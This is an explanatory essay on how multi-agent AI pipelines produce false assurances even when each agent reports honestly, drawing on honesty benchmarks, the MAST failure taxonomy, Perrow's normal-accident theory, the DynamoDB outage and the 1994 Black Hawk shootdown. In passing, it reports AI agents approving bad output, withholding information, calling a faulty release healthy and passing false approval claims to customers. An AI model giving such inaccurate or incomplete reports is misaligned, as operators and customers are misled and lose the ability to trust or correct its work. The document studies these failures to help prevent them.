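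Testers can score each agent's honesty by saving a copy of its session just before it reports and asking the copy neutral questions, which doesn't disturb the run. Agents without a settled belief need their own category, as in MASK. For a sensor or a script, testers can only check whether the status it reports meets its interface contract.

Each run then falls into one of four groups:

| | Every component was honest | At least one component was dishonest |
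|---|---|---|
| **The reader's conclusion was true** | The pipeline worked or was lucky | The dishonesty did not mislead the reader this time |
| **The reader's conclusion was false** | System-level misrepresentation | The dishonesty may have misled the reader |

The testers also have to check whether each report implied the conclusion its reader drew, because a pipeline can reach true conclusions by luck. For the runs in the last group, they could replace the dishonest report with an honest one and see whether the reader still draws a false conclusion.

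Errors in scoring honesty accumulate along the chain, as bad inferences do. If each component were scored correctly 86.4% of the time, the level of agreement that Ren and colleagues found, and the errors were independent, all five components would be scored correctly in only about 48% of runs. The label "every component was honest" would then be unreliable, and testers would have to check important runs by hand. Testers can more easily establish whether the reader's conclusion was false, because they planted the facts.

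### Failure taxonomies and final-state benchmarks

Many benchmarks for AI agents check only the final state, such as whether a database contains the right entries or whether software passes its tests. Such a benchmark would have detected the missing records if it had counted them after the queue emptied. However, it would have recorded the same failure whether C had reassured the operator or warned that 60 copies were missing, although the warning would have saved the records. It would also have passed a pipeline whose copies all succeeded by luck.

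Other researchers read the records of failed runs and classify what went wrong. Cemri and colleagues published the best-known scheme, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records from seven frameworks for building agent teams into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. "Misalignment" here covers breakdowns in communication and coordination, and doesn't imply that any agent has bad values. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the groups' shares at about 42%, 37% and 21%, based on more than 200 records.

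Several of the 14 kinds describe the backup quite well. C went ahead despite an ambiguous "done", which counts in MAST as a failure to ask for clarification, and approved a wrong result, which counts as incorrect verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents and put incorrect verification at 9.1%, failure to ask for clarification at 6.8% and withholding of information at 0.8%. Agents in that sample approved bad output about eleven times as often as they withheld relevant information from a colleague. The study also found that verification failures strongly predicted failure of the whole task.

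A case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) resembles the backup even more closely. Agents estimated a probability in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had supplied substantial evidence. The paper classifies this as inadequate output checking. Another case, in which agents settled on a midpoint between their views, did not fit any single MAST category.

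Designers can use MAST to decide where to look for faults, but its labels don't depend on what an agent believed. "Incorrect verification" applies both to an agent that misread a log and to one that knew the log showed failures and approved the result anyway. The taxonomy also starts from task failures, so it could miss a run that achieved its goal but misinformed its user.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out a further limit of MAST's evidence. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared a workspace and a coordinating program. When agents work for different people and keep private information, some familiar failures get worse, and others appear that have no equivalent in MAST. The same act can even be faithful to one agent's employer and fail another's. Scoring each agent's honesty would not capture this, because both agents might be reporting exactly what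 they believe.

The methods would give quite different verdicts on the lost records:

| Method | What the tester compares | Likely verdict on the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty test such as MASK | Each statement with its author's belief | All three agents were honest |
| Test for omitted obstacles | The report with the obstacles the agent met | Pass, because no agent noticed an obstacle |
| Final-state benchmark | The stored copies with the goal | Fail, with 940 of 1,000 copies |
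| MAST | The record of the run with 14 kinds of failure | Failure to ask for clarification, incorrect verification |
| System-level test | The operator's conclusion with the facts, and each report with its author's belief | False conclusion, although every agent was honest |

Only the last row identifies the false assurance and also rules out a lie. Failure-attribution benchmarks instead test whether the agent and step that caused a failure can be identified.

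### What developers can say in reply

Developers test for more than lying. Their tests for unmentioned obstacles and dishonest summaries address faults that would damage any pipeline, as does research on upward deception. An Anthropic system card also describes the faulty release that Mythos 5 called healthy, which shows that a developer can examine everyday work as well as test scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a section on unintended communication between agents. The section's headings concern agents that seek out or respond to messages when they should not, but agents can also misunderstand each other when they exchange only authorised messages.

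Better models may also repair bad handoffs. A more careful C would have asked the storage service for a count, whatever A meant by "done". But Cemri and colleagues, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), write that improvements in the underlying models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", and that even organisations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed. They wrote this in 2025 about much weaker models, so for current models it is better read as a prediction than a finding. Still, no model can check a fact that its tools don't let it see. If the storage service offered no way to count its copies, C could at best tell the operator that it did not know.

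Ren and colleagues designed MASK to measure whether a model contradicts its beliefs, so it would also be unfair to criticize the test for failing to certify pipelines. One advantage of a narrow test is that its result applies to the model wherever a customer uses it, while a system-level result applies to one pipeline and may stop being valid as soon as someone changes a tool or a prompt. A developer with thousands of business customers also could not test every pipeline those customers build.

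The company that connects the agents therefore usually has to run the system-level test. In the backup case, the log always ran an hour late, so one trial with a planted failure would probably have exposed the problem before the operator deleted anything.

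## Are accidents of this kind unavoidable?

Testers can only plant failures they have thought of. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems nobody can think of every possible failure, so serious accidents will eventually happen even if everyone is careful. If that is true of AI pipelines, better testing will reduce false reports but not eliminate them, and a company may have to ask whether some pipelines are worth running.

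### Complexity and coupling

Perrow developed the theory after the Three Mile Island accident. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), first published in 1984, defines a normal accident as one in which several failures interact unexpectedly because of the system's structure. "Normal" does not mean frequent. As Perrow puts it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Two properties make a system prone to such accidents.

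One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan or operators cannot see. The tanker Dauntless Colocotronis scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and oil leaked from a cargo tank into the pump room next to it. The oil then seped past a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The cargo and the engine affected each other because they were close together, not because anyone had designed a link between them.

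The other is tight coupling, which means the process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack in time, supplies or staff. Only safety devices that designers built in beforehand are likely to help. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or improvise.

Perrow placed systems on a chart according to both properties:

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
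|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms, mining |

When a dam fails, people may be unable to stop the flood, but they can understand what happened. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but its staff have time to find a substitute teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a nuclear plant, interactions are hidden and people have too little time to work them out. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, Perrow recommends that society redesign, scale back or abandon such systems if they could kill hundreds of people at once.

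Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding safeguards. Perrow thought this could make matters worse, because each safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Safeguards can also encourage risk-taking. Managers approved the fatal cold-weather launch of the space shuttle Challenger partly because its joints had a second seal, which failed after the first one did.

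### Why Perrow did not start with the operators

The operators at Three Mile Island cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and many people blamed them for the accident. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, calls most such mistakes "retrospective errors", because they look like errors only once someone understands the accident. The operators and some of the manufacturer's experts feared overfilling the pressurizer. The operators had no instrument that directly measured the water in the core, and they had to decide about the cooling water before anyone could know which decision was right. After the accident the manufacturer sent out new instructions, but within months these proved dangerous at another plant and were revised to be closer to the old ones.

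Perrow also distrusted the evidence against operators. If an operator breaks a rule and prevents an accident, nobody investigates, so the record contains mainly violations that ended badly. Investigators tend to blame whatever conditions they find at the scene, without checking how many other plants had the same conditions and no accident. Retraining an operator is also cheaper for a company than redesigning a plant.

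This is a good warning against hindsight, but it doesn't excuse every mistake. According to Perrow, the operators misread the drain pipe's temperature as 230°F, but even that was a sign of an open valve under their own emergency procedure. The operator in the backup example has a better defence, since nothing in C's message suggested a problem.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Other researchers asked why some dangerous organisations have so few accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Dulac and colleagues summarise the features that this research credits for their success:

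- Leaders treat safety and performance as shared priorities.
- Junior staff can act in an emergency, within a clear chain of command.
- The organisation learns from near misses and simulations as well as accidents.
- People and equipment back each other up.

On an aircraft carrier, for instance, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, and at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops the planes. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned this research into advice for managers.

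The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in 1993, using accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons, and found that Perrow's theory explained them better. Training was often ineffective, and organisations failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons, partly because they were protecting their own interests. Sagan later argued that backups may do more harm than good. This account of Sagan's work relies on a summary by Perrow, who is a party to the dispute. A supporter of the high-reliability view could answer that none of those near misses became a nuclear war.

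Dulac and colleagues criticise both sides. They argue that the high-reliability researchers chose systems that were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone landings in bad weather. The good records of these organisations therefore seem to support Perrow. But Dulac and colleagues also call Perrow too pessimistic, because designers can do more than add backups. They can remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. They can also limit the damage without predicting its cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats. Perrow would have agreed with much of this, because he had praised air traffic control for becoming less tightly coupled.

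Their more important criticism is that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable components can still be unsafe. The Mars Polar Lander crashed after its legs unfolded during descent and produced stray signals. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified. A and B were reliable in the same way, and making them more reliable would not have saved the 60 records. Leveson's own method for investigating accidents starts from this distinction.

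### Could any evidence refute the theory?

Critics have charged that no evidence could prove Perrow's theory wrong. A long period without accidents does not contradict it, because normal accidents are rare, and neither does an accident with an obvious culprit, because Perrow does not count it as normal. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) held that disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger had confirmed Perrow's warnings. Perrow himself thought none of them was truly a normal accident, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes.

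Perrow (2012) excludes the Fukushima nuclear disaster for the same reason in *Getting to Catastrophe* and describes a normal accident as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe". Most investigations find somebody who could have tried harder, so a strict reader might conclude that normal accidents hardly ever happen. The chart poses a similar danger. If researchers call a system loosely coupled because it has had few accidents, its safety record can no longer count as evidence.

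Some of Perrow's claims are easier to test. In 1981 Perrow predicted about sixteen more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the United States within five years, though checking this requires first deciding what counts as serious. Perrow also accepted some unwelcome evidence. When computer dates changed from 1999 to 2000, many small failures occurred but did not spread, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

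The most useful version of the theory is that complex and tightly coupled systems have more accidents than others. Researchers can test this if they rate the systems before looking at their accident records. Perrow cites a study of the petroleum industry that measured both properties and supported the theory. But comparing systems cannot show that an accident in any particular one is inevitable.

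### Two programs and an empty address record

On 19 October 2025 DynamoDB, a widely used database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. Programs find the service through the Domain Name System (DNS), which works like an address book for the internet. AWS had automated the updating of these addresses. One program regularly wrote a new plan listing the servers that should receive traffic, and three copies of another program, in separate locations, put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what went wrong:

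1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It was, so the copy began applying it but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The delayed copy, still relying on its original check, replaced the newer plan with its own.
4. The clean-up then deleted that plan because it was so old, which removed every address for the service.

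The deletion also blocked further updates, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Customers could reach DynamoDB again within three hours, but related problems lasted until the following afternoon. At one point, health checks marked working equipment as faulty because new servers had joined before their network settings arrived. Automatic systems took this equipment out of service until engineers switched that response off.

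Like B with the error log, the delayed copy acted on a check that was accurate when it was made but had since gone out of date. The outage also fits Perrow's view of safeguards, since AWS ran three copies for resilience and the failure came from an interaction between two of them. Another safeguard failed because it did not cover the fault that occurred. The customer support website could bypass an account-data system if that system did not respond successfully, but it responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not start and customers could not get in.

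It is less clear that the outage was unavoidable. Joe Vaccaro, a Cisco executive, writes in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) that the two systems "were each working correctly". AWS calls the cause a "latent defect", a race condition in which the result depends on which process acts first. Both descriptions are reasonable, because each system followed its rules, but the rules were faulty. Programmers have long known about race conditions, and a second check immediately before the update could have caught the stale plan. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. This outage was therefore avoidable, but one of the world's most experienced cloud companies did not find the fault in time, which suggests that others like it remain.

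### Which AI pipelines fit the theory?

Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in 2018, before companies had teams of language-model agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has since examined such teams within a single company. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six ways in which a team of individually safe agents can fail:

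| Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent makes an unexpected mistake and the others build on it |
| Communication failures | Agents misinterpret or lose information, or get stuck in loops |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents based on similar models fail on the same inputs |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an error instead of judging it independently |
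| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what others know or will do |
| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues its own goal, and the overall result suffers |

Several of the causes they list resemble Perrow's. Each agent sees only part of the situation, and an early misunderstanding can set off a chain of errors that gets harder to reverse.

One of their invented examples closely resembles the backup. During a power cut, an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail but cannot yet carry a full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. Thousands switch on appliances, and the substation fails again.

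Perrow's two properties help to show where such a misunderstanding is most dangerous. The word "coupling" needs some care here, because *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar. In Perrow's sense, the important questions are whether anyone can slow the process, check it or undo it:

| Pipeline | Hidden interaction | Can people slow, check or undo it? |
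|---|---|---|
| Backup, before the deletion | The error log ran an hour late | Yes, the operator could wait or ask for a count |
| Backup, after the deletion | The same | No, 60 records had no other copy |
| Helios, the simulated company | Agents rewrote one another's accounts | Yes, staff could correct the record and issue the credit later |
| Substation announcement | "Stable" had two meanings | Yes before publication, but hardly once demand rose |
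| DynamoDB addresses | Two copies acted on different plans | Hardly, because the deletion took effect at once |

Nothing forced the operator to delete the originals that night, so the backup was loosely coupled until the deletion. Perrow would probably not have called the loss a normal accident, because a single count of the stored copies would have prevented it. Many AI pipelines that write reports are also loosely coupled, since a person can usually read a report again the next day. They become tightly coupled when a company lets a program act on the report immediately. Their agents also depend on indirect information, almost by design, which is one of Perrow's marks of complexity. C, for example, saw two notes about the stored records but never the records themselves.

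Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured how often one kind of false report reaches a customer. In their simulated sales team, a finance manager is personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee has not approved it. Agents pass the information through summaries and a customer database before one of them emails the customer. Across ten AI models, 38 of 150 final emails (25%) were wrong about whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. Every model made this mistake, at rates from 1 in 15 to 9 in 15. False information appeared at a handoff in 96 cases, and the teams corrected it in 60 of them before it reached the customer.

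Ma and colleagues then had AI agents diagnose and repair this workflow and four others with different faults, such as payments that together exceeded a limit. They ran each repaired workflow 20 times using a single model. The original fault reappeared in 3 of the 100 runs, each time as a false statement about the discount. The other four repairs had no failures, though 20 clean runs of a workflow are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Three failures in 20 don't show that the discount repair worked either, because the rate before it was 25% across all the models. New audits of the 100 runs reported 30 further problems, most of them related risks or ordinary operating failures. Perrow would have expected some of this, but the results also show that people can find particular faults and greatly reduce them.

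### False reports are easier to stop than explosions

Calling accidents unavoidable claims little about a pipeline that runs often. If a nightly job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false report and the nights are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 31% within a year and 67% within three. No company can reduce that chance to zero, so in this sense Perrow's conclusion holds for almost any pipeline. But a false report, unlike an explosion, usually does no harm until someone acts on it, which leaves time to catch it.

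Even military early warning, which Perrow placed among the most dangerous systems, has stopped false reports in this way. Perrow describes an alarm at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. NORAD's equipment constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a two. The staff knew what they had told the equipment to send but could not see what it sent, a problem Perrow compares to the valve light at Three Mile Island. Air crews started their engines, but the satellites and radar showed no missiles, so NORAD knew the alarm was false. When it recurred three days later, the staff dismissed it in less than three minutes. NORAD later changed the message format and installed monitors that showed the outgoing signal.

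The case for calling an accident unavoidable is strongest when a pipeline has neither independent evidence nor time to use it. The staff had independent evidence and just enough time to use it. The backup operator had plenty of time but no independent evidence, and the DynamoDB programs acted too quickly for anyone to intervene.

False reports are worse than chemical plant explosions in one respect, because they can go unnoticed. A customer who receives an email about an approved discount has no reason to doubt it, and the backup company might not notice that its 60 records were missing until a customer asked for one. By the time someone discovers a false report, other people may have relied on it, and the logs that could explain it may be gone.

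## How do investigators explain an accident in which everyone reported honestly?

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The sky was clear, and a radar aircraft was directing traffic in the area. Pilots and controllers exchanged short reports in the minutes before the attack. As far as anyone has shown, those reports were honest, but the lead pilot concluded that the helicopters were Iraqi. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) uses the accident to teach an investigation method that looks for explanations in how people and organisations controlled the whole system.

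### The shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. Army helicopters carried people and supplies there. Each day, fighters had to search this no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before anyone else entered. An AWACS, a radar plane that works like an airborne control tower, kept track of the traffic. Leveson's book and GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's investigative agency, describe what happened:

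1. The helicopters entered the zone before the fighters, as they often did. They checked in with the AWACS, landed at Zakhu, just inside Iraq, and later reported leaving for a town deeper in the zone.
2. Mountains blocked their signals. The AWACS computer kept moving their symbol across the screens at its last known speed and direction, until a controller deleted it about a minute after the F-15s entered the zone.
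3. The lead F-15 pilot detected a slow, low aircraft and reported it. A controller replied "clean there", meaning that the AWACS had no radar contact at that spot.
4. The pilot reported it again, and this time the answer was "hits there", meaning that the AWACS had a radar contact too. "Paint there" would have meant a friendly aircraft.
5. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, took them for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used, and asked the pilot of the second F-15, the wingman, to confirm. The wingman said "tally two". Both pilots then fired.

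About seven minutes had passed since the first radar contact.

The lead pilot understood "tally two" as confirmation that the helicopters were Hinds. The wingman later testified that it meant only that both aircraft were in sight. They also disagreed about the order of events, and official hearings reached different conclusions about it. According to the wingman, the lead pilot had already announced the attack, so the identification seemed settled. The wingman first reported to investigators identifying the helicopters as neither friendly nor hostile, but six months later testified to being able to identify them as Hinds. If the first statement is right, "tally two" was true but misleading, like "done" in the backup example.

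The electronic identification also failed. Friendly aircraft carried a device that answered a radio query with a code. The helicopters were using code 42, which was correct outside the zone, instead of code 52. The president of the Air Force's accident board concluded that this was why the F-15s received no answer. GAO said that conclusion was wrong, because a later analysis of the pilots' settings showed that some of their queries should have produced an answer regardless of the code. A separate, encrypted query got a friendly answer for about a second and then none for four or five seconds. Nobody has fully explained either result. The AWACS was meanwhile receiving friendly signals from the same helicopters.

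### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It gives instructions, receives feedback on the results and relies on a process model, which is its picture of the current situation. An accident happens when the controllers together fail to maintain a safety constraint, a condition needed to prevent a hazard.

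A controller that is wrong about the system it controls can do harm even when it follows its instructions perfectly. It may have been wrong from the start, or its feedback may be missing, late or misread. Leveson cites a basic principle of systems theory, that no control system performs better than "its measuring channel".

CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is the corresponding method of investigation. The investigator names the hazard and the constraints, draws the control structure and sets out the events, then analyses the physical equipment and works up through the organisation. For each controller, the investigator asks what it was supposed to do, what it did, and why that seemed right given the information it had. The investigator then examines how the controllers coordinated and how the system had changed over time, and makes recommendations.

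The hazard in Iraq was that someone would mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat and shoot at it. To prevent this, pilots had to know who was in the zone, the AWACS crew had to track every aircraft and warn fighters about friendly ones, and commanders had to make sure all flights could communicate.

The President and the Secretary of Defense were at the top of the control structure and approved the rules for using force. Under them, the US European Command oversaw a task force in Turkey. Under the task force commander, an air component controlled the fighters and the AWACS, while a separate Army centre ran the helicopter missions. The air component also had tactical control of the helicopters, but most of its key staff did not think coordinating them was their job.

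| Controller | What it was meant to do | What it did | Why that seemed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead F-15 pilot | Identify the aircraft and report to the command officer on the AWACS | Attacked after one brief pass, without reporting to that officer | Every briefing indicated that no friendly aircraft was there |
| Wingman | Confirm the identification | Said "tally two" and fired | The lead pilot had already called the aircraft Hinds |
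| Command officer on the AWACS | Enforce the rules for using force | Did not intervene | Expected the pilots to ask first, and thought "engaged" meant a closer look |
| En-route controller on the AWACS | Hand the helicopters over to the zone's controller | Kept them, then deleted their symbol | Most helicopter trips went only a few miles into the zone |
| Zone controller on the AWACS | Warn fighters about friendly aircraft | Gave no warning | Had never spoken to the helicopters |
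| Black Hawk pilots | Use the zone's code and radio frequency | Used the ones for outside the zone | Their orders gave no second code, and commanders had approved the frequency |
| Task force commander | Make sure that Army and Air Force flights were coordinated | Left serious gaps in place | Had seen signs that coordination was working |

The lead pilot had consulted many sources. A sheet strapped to the pilot's knee listed the F-15s as the first aircraft in the zone. The daily orders mentioned the helicopters but gave "as required" instead of departure times. The pilot learned nothing more from the morning briefing, a sheet of late changes, a radio call after starting the engines, or another before entering the zone. These sources largely repeated the same incomplete plan, so their apparent agreement was weak evidence that the zone was empty.

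Looking at the helicopters added little evidence about what they were. The lead pilot passed them at over 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side, and said he glanced at them three times, for less than 1.25 seconds each. The helicopters were dark green against a green valley and carried extra fuel tanks that made them resemble Hinds. None of the pilots' training pictures showed Black Hawks with these tanks. When the accident board recreated the pass, its test pilots could not identify the helicopters or see the American flags painted on them.

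### The missing feedback

On the evening before the shootdown, the task force's communications centre had a written schedule that named the helicopters' destinations. The task force's commanding general had personally approved the trip. The Army centre had sent the information up to the task force, but nobody passed it to the air component because no procedure existed for doing so. The F-16 squadrons had the helicopters' schedules because their pilots often flew low and their staff went to collect the details, but the F-15 squadron across the street did not have them.

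This misled the commander as well. He flew with the F-16s and saw helicopter times in their briefings, so he assumed that every squadron received them. He had also flown dozens of times as a passenger on the Black Hawks and heard their pilots report positions to the AWACS by code name, so he believed that the AWACS was following them. But the en-route controller did not know which town the code name "Lima" referred to, and had to search for the list after the accident. The controller had acknowledged the helicopters' calls, but the exchange did not show whether anyone had understood the destination.

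On the AWACS, the surveillance officer tried to draw attention to the lost helicopters by placing an arrow on the screen of the senior director, who supervised the controllers. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds. He later explained that the crew assumed the helicopters had landed and removed their symbol to avoid sending commanders on the ground an inaccurate picture. This was a reasonable way to avoid showing a false position, but an empty patch of screen looks the same whether no aircraft is there or the crew has lost track of one.

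Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had also complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often. They asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but received new radios only after the shootdown.

Some of these gaps lay between two controllers' areas of responsibility. The surveillance officer thought the job covered only aircraft south of the zone, while other controllers thought it included unidentified aircraft everywhere. Leveson describes a similar problem at a steel plant, where a signal between two departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to repair it.

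### Practical drift

The written rules would probably have prevented the shootdown if everyone had followed them. In *Friendly Fire*, his book about the accident, Scott Snook says people didn't follow them because of what he calls practical drift, in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

Planners write strict rules with the worst case in mind. When the worst case does not occur, each group adjusts the rules to suit its own work. The changes save time and nothing goes wrong, so they become normal. But each group still expects the others to follow the original rules, which becomes dangerous when the groups suddenly depend on one another.

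For example, en-route controllers stopped handing helicopters over to the zone controller because it seemed pointless when they would take them back a few minutes later. This caused no accident while the helicopters stayed near the border. But on 14 April they flew much deeper into the zone, and the controller advising the F-15s had never been in contact with them. Commanders had similarly relaxed the rule that fighters must enter the zone first, making an exception for helicopters near the border, but the fighter pilots did not know about the exception.

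Drift explains only part of the accident. About two years before it, someone on the air component's staff introduced the second identification code, which appeared in the Air Force's copy of the daily orders but not in the copy that the Army received electronically. The helicopter pilots never received this rule, so they could not have drifted from it. Leveson calls it "asynchronous evolution" when one part of a system changes and the others do not adjust. Commanders could have found the missing code by comparing the two sets of orders, but they would have had to watch a crew at work to find the missing handovers.

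### Root causes and Swiss cheese

The accident board's president described the causes as a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force, continued with the failure to integrate Army and Air Force flights and with the AWACS crew's mistakes, and ended with the misidentification and the wingman's failure to admit uncertainty. An Air Force task force of more than 120 people later named just two breakdowns in individual performance: the AWACS crew's failure to give the pilots an accurate picture and the pilots' misidentification.

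These events all happened, but an investigator who works backwards along the chain has to stop somewhere, and often stops at a person. On a chain of events, for example, the Black Hawk pilots failed to switch to the radio frequency for the zone, and the obvious remedy is to train them better. But the task force's commanding general testified that he had been told that keeping the old frequency was a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. Nobody had added Black Hawks to the list of aircraft that F-15 pilots had to contact without using the anti-jamming mode, and more training for the helicopter pilots would not have corrected that list.

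According to Leveson, only one published account mentions this decision. Its author, Joan Piper, was the mother of one of the victims and learned of the decision at the public hearings.

Leveson's view is that such an accident has no "root cause". The explanation is a control structure that could not maintain its safety constraints in the circumstances. This can sound evasive, but it produced specific remedies. After the shootdown, the Air Force put helicopter times in the daily orders, AWACS crews had to broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters, and helicopter pilots had to check in by radio at least every 20 minutes in flight. (The Air Force did not need STAMP to think of these, since Leveson's analysis came later.)

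The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is probably the best-known alternative. It represents an organisation's defences as slices of cheese with holes, which are either mistakes by people on the spot or older weaknesses in design or management. An accident happens when the holes line up. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the shootdown similarly, as a failure of "a series of safeguards".

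An investigator using Reason's model could find many of the same facts, including those about management. But the model's row of slices suggests separate barriers, and in Iraq the barriers affected one another. The missing helicopter times alone weakened at least half a dozen checks. The command officer stayed silent because he expected the pilots to ask for guidance, while the pilots had reason to believe that he was listening and would object. A diagram of who had to tell whom shows these connections more clearly.

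### The backup as a control problem

In the backup example, the hazard is deleting a record's only copy, and the safety constraint is that another readable copy must exist before one is deleted.

| Controller | What it did | Why that seemed right | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Sent 1,000 requests and wrote "done" | Its job was to send them | The result of each write |
| Agent B | Read an empty log and wrote "no errors" | It did not know about the delay | The time up to which the log was complete |
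| Agent C | Assured the operator that all records had copies | Both notes were reassuring | A count of stored copies |
| Operator | Deleted the originals | C's message was unqualified | The evidence behind C's message |
| Pipeline's designer | Let the deletion depend on C's message | Earlier backups may have succeeded | How often "complete" backups lacked copies |

The last row is the main addition to the earlier analysis of handoffs. For up to an hour, a failed copy was neither A's responsibility nor B's, much like the steel plant's broken signal. The designer could have assigned someone to watch the queue, or blocked the deletion until there was a count.

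An investigator would also ask whether the pipeline had drifted. Perhaps an employee used to count the copies by hand and stopped after a hundred successful nights. The company would then need to find out why the check came to seem unnecessary, because employees could drop a new check for the same reason.

### Does a systems explanation let people off?

The military investigated 14 officers over the shootdown. Only the AWACS senior director faced a court martial, which acquitted him. Ten others received punishments or administrative measures, mostly letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. Both pilots received reprimands. The Air Force's chief of staff later disqualified them from aviation service for three years and barred three members of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least as long.

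Critics object that systems explanations excuse people who behaved badly, and GAO's review partly supports them. The accident board concentrated on failures of command, partly because of how far it thought operations had deteriorated. Its report did not discuss the F-15 pilots' duty to report an unidentified aircraft to the command officer, who had the authority to stop them. About a week before the accident, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored such an officer's order to break off an encounter, and the air component's director of operations had responded by stressing the duty again. Officials also told GAO that the helicopters had posed no threat and that the pilots had no reason to hurry. One official suggested that rivalry with the F-16 pilots may have contributed.

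An investigator using CAST can include such facts. Leveson lists eight inadequate decisions by the lead pilot, including the haste and the failure to report. But the method has a bias, because the analyst must assume that most people have good intentions and then look for reasons why their actions made sense. An analyst can nearly always find such reasons. CAST is therefore a poor tool for telling an honest mistake from a reckless one, and Leveson accepts that STAMP models will probably not be useful in lawsuits because they do not assign blame. A company may need a second inquiry for that purpose, drawing on moral theories of shared fault.

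Blame also makes evidence less reliable. On the day of the shootdown, the task force commander started a safety investigation, in which the Air Force promises witnesses confidentiality so that they will speak freely. The Secretary of Defense replaced it the same day with an accident investigation, which gave the public more information but collected evidence for possible disciplinary action. Leveson reports that the pilots' accounts changed considerably over the following week, and nobody can now tell which version was more accurate.

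Many organisations try to balance these needs through a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but remain answerable for reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that somebody has to draw the line between the two after the event, usually knowing how badly things turned out, so it matters who has that power. He also argues that systems thinking doesn't let people off, because they can be accountable without being punished, by explaining what they did and helping to prevent a repetition.

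This is persuasive for the en-route controller, whose account revealed a practice that other crews shared, but less so for a pilot who knew about the duty to report and ignored it, because colleagues might conclude that the rule was optional.

### Do different analysts reach the same findings?

An explanation is more convincing if several analysts reach it independently, but accounts of the shootdown differ considerably. Snook attributes part of the confusion on the AWACS to a broken console, which made the en-route controller move away from the zone controller, and to a crew that had never trained together. Leveson doubts both points, because crews normally left helicopters with the en-route controller regardless of where people sat, and even experienced instructors were unsure who was responsible for the helicopters.

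These analysts had different aims, methods and evidence, so their disagreements do not show how reliable CAST is. A direct test would be to give several trained analysts the same file and compare their results. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson hoped for a "less subjective" understanding of accidents. In her later book, she claims that STAMP helps to separate facts from interpretation, but acknowledges that which events analysts choose and how much weight they give them are often subjective. Analysts will therefore probably agree more about whether the daily orders listed helicopter times than about how much the omission mattered.

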